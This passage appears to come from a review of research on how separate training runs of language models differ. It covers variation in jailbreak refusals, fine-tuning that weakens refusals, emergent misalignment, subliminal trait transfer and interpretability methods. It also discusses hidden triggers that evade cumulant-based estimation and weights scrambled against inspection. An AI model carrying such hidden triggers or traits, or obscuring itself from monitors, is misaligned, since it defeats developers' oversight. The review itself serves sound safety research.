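For about the first 16 training steps, all the runs gave nearly equal probability to every token. Up to about step 256, they converged sharply as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the preceding text, each in its own way, and diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell almost continuously throughout, so the runs got better at predicting text even while they diverged.

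This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' finding that wide networks agree on typical predictions. But Fehlauer and colleagues' runs converged on common tokens and on function words such as "the", while ending further apart on rare tokens than before training. Jailbreak prompts are also unusual text, so models may keep disagreeing about them even as their average predictions converge. Fehlauer and colleagues studied only pretrained models that had not learned to refuse, so their results don't show whether this happens.

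### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Most other studies of seeds and safety fine-tune one pretrained model several times, so they don't measure the variation between pretraining runs. However, they can use larger models and study other kinds of behaviour.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each of the four combinations of model and dataset, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In all four combinations, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, two models that differed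 only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

Some of that difference comes from sampling noise. With 440 requests, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over no more than about 5 points, so the seed probably contributed to the 9-point range. But this was the widest range among many comparisons. The fine-tuning data had a larger and clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less, and after one pass through one of the datasets it fell.

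### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for it in 12 open models, with two fine-tuning seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences. They had a judge score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, and counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the other.

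Two models met this test with both seeds, and three met it with only one:

| Model | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

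The yes-or-no test exaggerates the effect of the seed. It counts a drop of 1.02 in one model as misalignment but not a drop of 0.99 in another. In all five models, both seeds moved the score in the same direction. But the drop roughly doubled between seeds in Llama-3.1-70B and tripled in Qwen3-30B-Base, so a researcher who tried only one seed could easily have missed the effect.

The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 or so steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer that stops training early to avoid misalignment would therefore need to test each run, because a stopping point that was safe for one run could be too late for another.

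As with jailbreaks, an overall rate may not show how a model misbehaves. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning 8 open models on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often had very different mixtures of the eight. These models differed in more than their seeds, so the result does not show how much the mixture varies between runs of the same training recipe.

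Some evidence suggests that the pattern is partly set before fine-tuning begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) predicts detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from the activity the test prompts produced in the original model. This fits the finding that post-trained copies of one pretrained model fail in nearly the same places.

### Bias and other learned habits

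Biases from pretraining also seem to persist through fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. Some bias scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but the overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. On a scale where higher values mean tighter clusters, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028.

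OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, any of which could explain the pattern, so it does not add clear evidence that the individual pretraining run matters. Only an experiment with several pretraining runs per recipe, like the one with jailbreaks, can distinguish the effect of the run from that of the recipe.

The effect of a training recipe is sometimes visible despite the variation between seeds. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a model to write in a different style and measured a side effect on questions about social groups, where the correct response was "unknown" because the questions gave too little information. The share of questions that the model answered anyway rose by an average of 0.82 percentage points over three seeds after style training and fell by an average of 1.53 points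 after training on the original, unstyled replies. The results of the two methods did not overlap.

However, with three runs of each method, such a complete separation would occur by chance one time in ten if the methods were equivalent. Results from another version of the training data, designed to keep replies short but cautious, varied so much across its three seeds that Han could not tell which feature of the style was responsible.

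Behaviour that the training examples demonstrate directly may vary less between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek. Two of the resulting versions averaged 76.2% and 76.4% on a reasoning test, but the third averaged 68.7%, and the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet all three versions reasoned in Greek, which the original models never did in 1,000 attempts. Most safety training also demonstrates refusals of particular kinds of request, so developers can expect every run to refuse plain examples of those kinds more consistently than unusual prompts that the training examples do not cover. The refusal experiment supports this to some extent, since the correlation between runs of one recipe was 0.890 on plainly harmful requests and 0.811 on jailbreaks.

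## How internal mechanisms vary between training runs

Two models that refuse different jailbreaks must differ internally. Interpretability researchers usually study only one trained model, so a developer that retrains it needs to know how much of the researchers' explanation still holds. That depends on how detailed the explanation is. A skill tends to appear at a similar point in training across runs, but the attention heads and neurons that implement it vary much more.

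### Differences that cannot affect behaviour

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged on every input. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 10! (about 3.6 million) orderings that all compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z).

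Rotations can be equally harmless. If one layer writes its signals with a matrix A, and the next layer reads them with a matrix B and no nonlinear step in between, then for any rotation R,

(BR⁻¹)(RA) = BA.

The signals have new coordinates, but every output is the same.

These differences still matter when reusing a tool. A monitor that reads neuron 460 in one model needs refitting for the next, even if the two models compute the same function. But the differences cannot make one model safer than the other, so a comparison of two runs should ignore them.

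### Which inputs a network treats as similar

A network's kernel, its table of similarities between inputs, does not depend on how the neurons are numbered. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure that scores the similarity of two networks' kernels from 0 to 1. Scores on this and similar measures tend to rise as models become more capable, even between a vision model and a language model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world.

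*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the rise comes from the size of the networks. For unrelated Gaussian signals in two layers of width d, the usual linear version of CKA is about d/(n + d) on n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.8 at a width of 4,000. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, which destroys any real relationship, and measuring how far the original score exceeded the shuffled ones.

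After this correction, the upward trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. It remained in a measure that counts how many of each input's k most similar inputs are the same in both networks. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 1%, whatever the width. Capable models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart they were.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on exact similarities, whereas the neighbour measure is local and ignores them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. In each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees had in common. Agreement on these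 links generally rose with model capacity too. Next, they multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ),

where D and D′ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. The stricter they made this requirement, the weaker the agreement and the flatter the trend, for neighbours as well as for trees.

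All of these results compare models with different designs and training data. Runs that share both should agree more closely, because mean-field theory predicts that even the kernels converge if the networks are wide enough. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) offers a little evidence for this agreement. It maps how the attention heads of a small language model respond to different tokens, and the maps for four seeds have nearly the same large-scale layout. The maps also show smaller differences, whose source the paper does not trace.

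### Different algorithms for the same sums

Networks can agree on every answer and still calculate it differently. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues worked out how some small transformers do it. The network places each number a at the angle 2πka/n on a circle, where n is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then finds the sum of the two angles with identities such as

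cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest at the correct answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their average is at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The average gets closer to the centre as the two points move apart. For opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, it falls on the centre and carries no information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. A pizza network can therefore be correct on every pair but less confident on some, whereas a clock network's confidence does not depend on the pair.

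The seed is one influence on which of the two algorithms a network learns. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), training settings can also determine this, and both algorithms can occur in the same network. The number of frequencies a network uses varies with its architecture. Transformers with one hidden layer used between three and eight, while simpler one-layer networks used all ⌊n/2⌋. Researchers tried to extend the clock account to other group operations, such as combining permutations, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, but later work found no similarities across these tasks.

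It is still unclear how fundamentally clocks and pizzas differ. The same paper proposes one abstract algorithm to cover the various solutions, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two transformer designs only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas. Both algorithms represent numbers as points on circles, so whether they count as one algorithm depends partly on how abstractly they are described.

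The choice of frequencies is a clearer case of a harmless difference. When n is prime, renaming every number a as ka turns one frequency into another, so all frequencies suit the task equally well. For n = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and a transformer that uses five of them can end up with any of 118,755 sets. An average over many runs would show all 29 as equally strong, even though each transformer uses only five.

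### The same error in nine runs, the same skill in different layers

Language models show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the Pythia language models prefer the repeated name, "John". At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names on only 32% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling.

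They traced the error to attention heads that develop at different times. Some heads copy the repeated name early in training, and another head later learns to suppress it. When the 160-million-parameter model was at its worst, the suppressing head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 93% at the end of training. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model raised its accuracy from 32% to 69%.

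Nine other runs of the 160-million-parameter model all made the same error. Their lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. In all nine, replacing the second mention with a third name shifted the model's preference towards the correct name. These tests measured only behaviour, so they do not show that the same kind of copying heads caused the error each time.

If the nine runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that skip the error would be 28%. But three of them came from a set meant to differ only in starting weights, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found, while preparing *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that the models in that set did not use different initialization seeds. Those three runs may therefore be closer to repeats than to independent runs. Counting them as one raises the bound to 35%.

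The components responsible for a behavior are less consistent between runs. Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 models from separate training runs. In both, sensitivity to the repeated name came before suppression, but the main suppressing head differed. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern in nine seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They looked for heads that help a model distinguish "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb" by attending from the noun to the adjective. In every seed, this attention increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

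A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer is not, because later layers can use results that are not yet available to earlier ones. In the main model, Rivière and Trott showed that switching off two layer-3 heads impaired its ability to tell the meanings apart. Someone who switched off the same heads in a seed whose key head is in layer 4 might wrongly conclude that attention to the adjective did not matter. When the ability develops is more consistent between runs than where it is located, though there is no evidence that the difference in location changes what the models do.

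### Neurons and dictionary features

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently respond to the same inputs across models. Most of these universal neurons have clear interpretations, and some have recognizable functions, such as switching off an attention head. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 Small runs, found that removing universal neurons significantly changed the models' predictions.

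This low figure is consistent with mean-field theory, in which the distribution of neuron types is the same in every wide network, because two large samples from one distribution need not contain matching members. Suppose two networks each have 3,072 neurons, and each neuron responds to a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, roughly the size of a GPT-2 Small layer. For a neuron in one network, the closest neuron in the other will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, so the two networks would have no matching neurons.

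Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder instead. This separate network, which has its own random seed, learns a large dictionary of directions and describes a layer's activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only that seed, keeping the language model and training data the same. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 by two separate measures. Two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Some of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single autoencoder probably misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

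Comparing two training runs using one autoencoder for each would therefore show large differences even if the networks were identical. Later papers confirm the problem but differ on its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports unique matches between seeds for fewer than 4% of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. These percentages are not directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

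Gerasimov and colleagues also attribute much of the instability to the choice of coordinates. Many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group in almost none. The individual unstable features differed each time, but together they covered nearly the same region of the space. In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

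Removing unstable features barely affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so this test could miss their effect on rare failures.

### A stable score from different features

Some differences between runs change which inputs a network gets wrong, with little effect on its overall accuracy. Microsoft Research describes an example from work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Ten WideResNet-28-10 image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-100 photographs with different seeds, had a mean accuracy of 81.51% and a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Averaging their outputs raised the accuracy to 84.69%, which could not happen if they all computed the same function.

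A standard deviation of 0.16 points in accuracy still allows the ten networks to disagree on many images. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so 0.16 points is 16 images. Suppose each network is independently right or wrong with equal probability on 1,024 of the images, and all ten agree on the rest. Any two networks then differ on about 512 images, but most of these differences cancel out in the total score, which has a standard deviation of only √(1,024/4) = 16 images.

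Allen-Zhu and Li propose that the networks learn different subsets of the useful features. A car, for example, is recognizable by its wheels, windows or headlights. Once a network has learned enough of these features to classify most cars, it has few misclassified cars left from which to learn the others, so it memorizes those cars instead. The features it learns first depend on the seed. They prove that training works this way on data with this structure, but the theorem does not show which features the ten CIFAR-100 networks actually learned.

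Suppose 90% of car photographs show wheels, windows and headlights, and the rest show just one of these features, divided equally among the three. A network that detects any two of the features classifies 96.7% of the photographs correctly, so networks that detect different pairs can get equal scores. A network that detects wheels and windows fails when only the headlights are visible, while one that detects windows and headlights fails when only the wheels are. Their scores could be very different on new photographs taken from the front, with the wheels hidden.

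Allen-Zhu and Li doubt the simpler explanation that averaging helps by removing random noise, partly because averaging 100 networks usually works no better than averaging ten. That is weak evidence, since averaging ten networks already removes 90% of the variance of any independent noise. Their experiments with artificial inputs are more persuasive. Averaging did not improve accuracy when the inputs were Gaussian or similar, and so had no separate features such as wheels or headlights to learn. They also trained a single network to copy the averaged outputs, and it reached 83.81% accuracy, so a single network evidently has room for more features than it normally learns.

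### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Two runs can also behave alike but respond differently to further training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) outlines the experiment, in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continues lists of numbers. A "student" model then trains on these lists, which never mention cats, and sometimes begins to express a love of cats.

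Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and offered a mathematical reason. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A small training step of size η towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

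Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Training on almost any of the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher. A student with different weights has different derivatives, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An ensemble average can miss this effect completely. Let s be the strength of a network's accidental link between cats and the number 87, and suppose s is +0.3 in half of all runs and −0.3 in the other half. The average of s is zero, even though every network has the link. Transfer uses the link twice, once when the teacher generates the numbers and once when the student learns from them. Its strength is therefore s² = 0.09 when teacher and student come from the same run, whatever the sign of s, and averages zero when they come from separate runs. A theorist could detect the effect by averaging s² over the ensemble, but would still not know which numbers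 are linked to cats in a particular model.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence that accidental links of this kind play a part. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the trait passed only through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They concluded that teacher and student must share their starting weights.

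Tang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this is not strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on lists from models without one. The table gives the share of students that chose the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median increase in that probability among those students:

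| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training data only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

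In every row, more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain. Sharing starting weights made transfer much stronger in the Pythia models, but in the OLMo models it gave no advantage over sharing neither the weights nor the data. When the student instead wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, even using the same model as teacher and student brought no consistent benefit.

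These results make sense if some links are common to many runs and others are accidental. If s is 0.4 in half of runs and −0.2 in the other half, its average is 0.1. Transfer then has a strength of 0.1 within a run and 0.01 between runs, which is weaker but no longer zero. Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal is very simple. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that had the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

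Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and an unwanted trait may spread this way even if every mention of it is removed from the text. Testing one pair of models does not show whether a trait will spread between another pair. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

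## Applying field-theory methods to one trained network

Networks trained in separate runs can fail on different prompts and contain different circuits, so a developer needs methods that start from its own model's weights. Several groups are trying to build such methods from field theory, using its cumulants, kernels and renormalization without averaging over independently trained networks.

| Method | What stays fixed | What varies |
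|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | All the weights | The input |
| Local learning coefficients and susceptibilities | The trained weights, at the centre of a small region | Weights drawn from that region |
| Circuits plus a background | A few circuits found in the network | The combined effect of everything else |
| Scale-aware interpretability | A coarse description of the network | The fine detail that the description omits |

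Researchers have tested cumulant propagation on random networks and the local methods on small trained ones. The other two are still proposals.

### Following a distribution through the layers

The usual way to find a network's average output over random inputs is to run it on many inputs and average the results (Monte Carlo sampling). Wu and colleagues instead start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer transforms it. They describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants up to some order K and drop the higher-order ones.

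The inputs are standard Gaussian, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Each layer first multiplies its incoming signals by a weight matrix W. If those signals have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the outgoing signals have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order k transforms in the same way, with k copies of W.

The nonlinearity is harder to handle because ReLU turns a Gaussian signal into a non-Gaussian one. Wu and colleagues use Hermite polynomials, a family that begins 1, z, z² − 1. These polynomials split any reasonable function of a Gaussian signal into constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts that are uncorrelated with one another. Keeping only the parts up to a given degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree in mean squared error.

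In the earlier example of a network with one hidden layer, one output had a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 1.36 over inputs. Suppose this output is now the signal into a neuron in a second hidden layer. If the signal is Gaussian, the neuron's average activity after ReLU is

0.68 × 0.72 + 1.17 × 0.337 ≈ 0.88.

Here 0.72 is the probability that the signal is positive, 1.17 is its standard deviation, and 0.337 is the height of the standard bell curve at 0.68/1.17 ≈ 0.58. The next weight matrix combines this average activity of 0.88 with those of the other neurons.

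The algorithm must also follow how neurons vary together. Two different neurons in a wide random layer usually have a small covariance c, of order 1/√n. After ReLU, their covariance is

p₁p₂·c + ½·d₁d₂·c² + …,

where p is the probability that a neuron's signal is positive and d is the signal's probability density at zero. If c is 0.1 and the second neuron's signal has mean 0 and variance 2, the first term is 0.036 and the second is only 0.0004. Little is lost by stopping after the first term.

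A neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the series is no longer a good approximation. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and similar terms separately, by expanding powers of the ReLU function. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number, a particular sum of cumulants of order K + 1 (for K = 1, the sum of the variances). When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped shrinking with width.

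With the refinements, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ for a fixed number of layers. A higher K requires more computation, since a layer of n neurons has about nᴷ cumulants of order K. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the largest table in a factorized form, which cuts computing time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that the factorized algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² inputs, each of which requires about n² operations per layer, so its running time is of order n²/ε². The factorized algorithm's running time is of order n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, independent Gaussian weights and a target ε² no larger than about 1/n². It bounds the average error over such networks.

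They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion sampled inputs per network to find the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling at K = 4. It also often did worse when compared by actual running time, because the researchers had not optimized the code.

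The results on rare events matter more for safety. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the algorithm had to estimate how often a signal exceeds 3. The algorithm was given about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. A sample of that size will usually miss an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that, or roughly 1 in 570,000. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

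It can do this because it estimates the tail of a distribution from the distribution's overall shape. Suppose a signal has an estimated mean of −1 and standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. The threshold is then four standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian signal would exceed it about 3 times in 100,000. The third cumulants correct this figure for skewness. The estimate doesn't require observing any input that exceeds the threshold.

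The method's main weakness on random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width that also governs how much random networks differ from one another. If so, going from 4 to 32 hidden layers at the same width would multiply the error by about 500 at K = 3, whereas the error from sampling does not grow this way with depth.

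In June 2026, ARC, the group behind the algorithm, announced a public contest to improve on it and acknowledged that even the case of random networks was unfinished. The first phase used networks with 32 hidden layers of width 256. In *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), one participant surveyed the published entries and found that refined forms of sampling had beaten cumulant methods. Tracking third-order cumulants improved the results by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32. The leading entrants did not publish their methods. Propagation still helped with sampling. One team used it to calculate the average activity in the sixth layer, and correcting their sampler with this average improved its result by a factor of 2.4.

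The second phase used networks with 16 layers of width 1,024, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Their depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as in the networks with four hidden layers on which Wu and colleagues did well.

### Why training breaks the approximation

Cumulant propagation can be run on any weights, including those of a trained network. But it drops the high-order cumulants because they are small for random weights, and training can make some of them large.

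Training can make a neuron's signal more skewed, to the point where a Gaussian may describe it badly. Suppose 256 independent neurons with equal variances, each with a third cumulant of 1, feed one neuron in the next layer, and the squares of the weights add up to 2. If the weights are equal in size and have random signs, most of the skewness cancels, and the receiving neuron's signal typically has a third cumulant of about 0.01. If the weights are equal in size but training has made them all positive, the third cumulant is 0.18. If training has moved all the weight onto a single incoming neuron, it is 2.8. The variance of the signal is the same in all three cases. A Gaussian still describes the second signal well, although its third cumulant is 16 times as large as in the first. The third signal is as skewed as a single neuron's, so a Gaussian may not describe it well.

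A hidden trigger would be even harder to detect. Suppose training produces a network that adds 10 to an output on one input in a million. The trigger changes the cumulant of order k by about 10ᵏ/10⁶, which is 0.00001 for the mean, 0.01 for the fourth cumulant and 1 for the sixth. An algorithm that stops at K = 4 would barely detect it. Computing every cumulant up to K = 6 is impractical, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 400 billion distinct sixth-order cumulants.

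Success with rare events in random networks is weak evidence about rare failures in trained ones. In a random network, the rare events are the ordinary tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A safety team also has to worry about failures from a separate mechanism, which may not be detectable from the centre of the distribution.

### Telling the algorithm where to look

As a remedy, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track. The advice would accumulate during training, with a small update after each gradient step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. The random network is the base case, and updating the advice after one training step would be the inductive step, which ARC does not yet have.

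*Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example of how much knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. Establishing independence is difficult, because a network trained to misbehave in one particular situation could easily make the conditions coincide.

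ARC doesn't expect a person to read the advice. It could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because its only purpose is to help an algorithm produce an accurate number. If this worked, a developer could learn that its model fails once in a billion conversations without learning why. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial explanation that a person can understand.

The advice could be a new probability distribution over weights, with enough structure that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. This would bring back an ensemble, but one built around a particular network. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated. A network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and then compute with the result. A good description of the weights would then be of little use for describing the scrambled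 values the network computes with.

Scrambling is also why ARC wants to watch training instead of examining only the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC argues that if a model's weights could be disguised this way, inspecting them after training could not recover the structure in the worst case, but someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed would still have it. Building this record, which ARC calls advice, might take as much computation as the training itself, doubling the computation needed to produce the model.

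The input distribution is a further obstacle, because no formula describes the prompts people send to a chatbot. ARC would estimate the distribution from examples. ARC considers this safe because training may have optimized the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has optimized the world's prompts to deceive them. That seems right for ordinary users, but less so for people searching for jailbreaks.

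### Sampling the neighbourhood of one network

Another way to study a single network is to vary its weights slightly and see what changes. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in general, provides tools for this. Simon and colleagues describe the AI safety researchers who use it as taking a Bayesian view and seeing training as a series of phase transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss.

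They start from the trained weights w* and define a probability distribution over nearby weights w:

p(w) ∝ exp( −b·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|² ).

Here b sets how strongly the distribution is weighted toward low values of the loss L, and γ sets how tightly it is concentrated around the trained weights w*. To draw samples, researchers continue training from w* while adding random noise at every step. The resulting local ensemble consists of slightly altered copies of one network, so it gives no information about what another training run would have produced.

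The local learning coefficient measures how much the loss rises across this ensemble:

λ = b · ( E_w[L(w)] − L(w*) ).

For a single weight with loss w², λ is 1/2 when b is large and γ has little effect. For the flatter loss w⁴, it is 1/4, and for a weight that does not affect the loss, it is 0. λ is therefore a kind of effective count of the weights that the loss constrains. A network with a million weights could have a λ of up to 500,000 if its loss curved upwards in every direction, but real networks have many flat directions and a much smaller λ.

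λ is closely related to the volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimated. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ describes how fast the volume shrinks and not how large it is. Researchers can follow λ during training to detect changes that the loss curve does not show, or calculate it for one attention head by letting only that head's weights vary.

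A single number cannot show what a head does, and susceptibilities are more informative. Suppose we replace a small share h of the training data with computer code. The loss changes from L to L + h·ΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The ensemble average of any observable φ then starts to change at the rate

d/dh E_w[φ] = −b · Cov_w(φ, ΔL).

This derivative, usually divided by b, is the susceptibility. The right-hand side involves only the original ensemble, so computing it doesn't require retraining the network on the new mixture. Physicists use the same relation to predict a magnet's response to a weak field from its random fluctuations when no field is applied.

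To study an attention head, researchers usually choose φ to be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move. A negative susceptibility to code means that changes to the head that raise the loss on ordinary text tend to raise it even more on code. This suggests that the head is useful for code.

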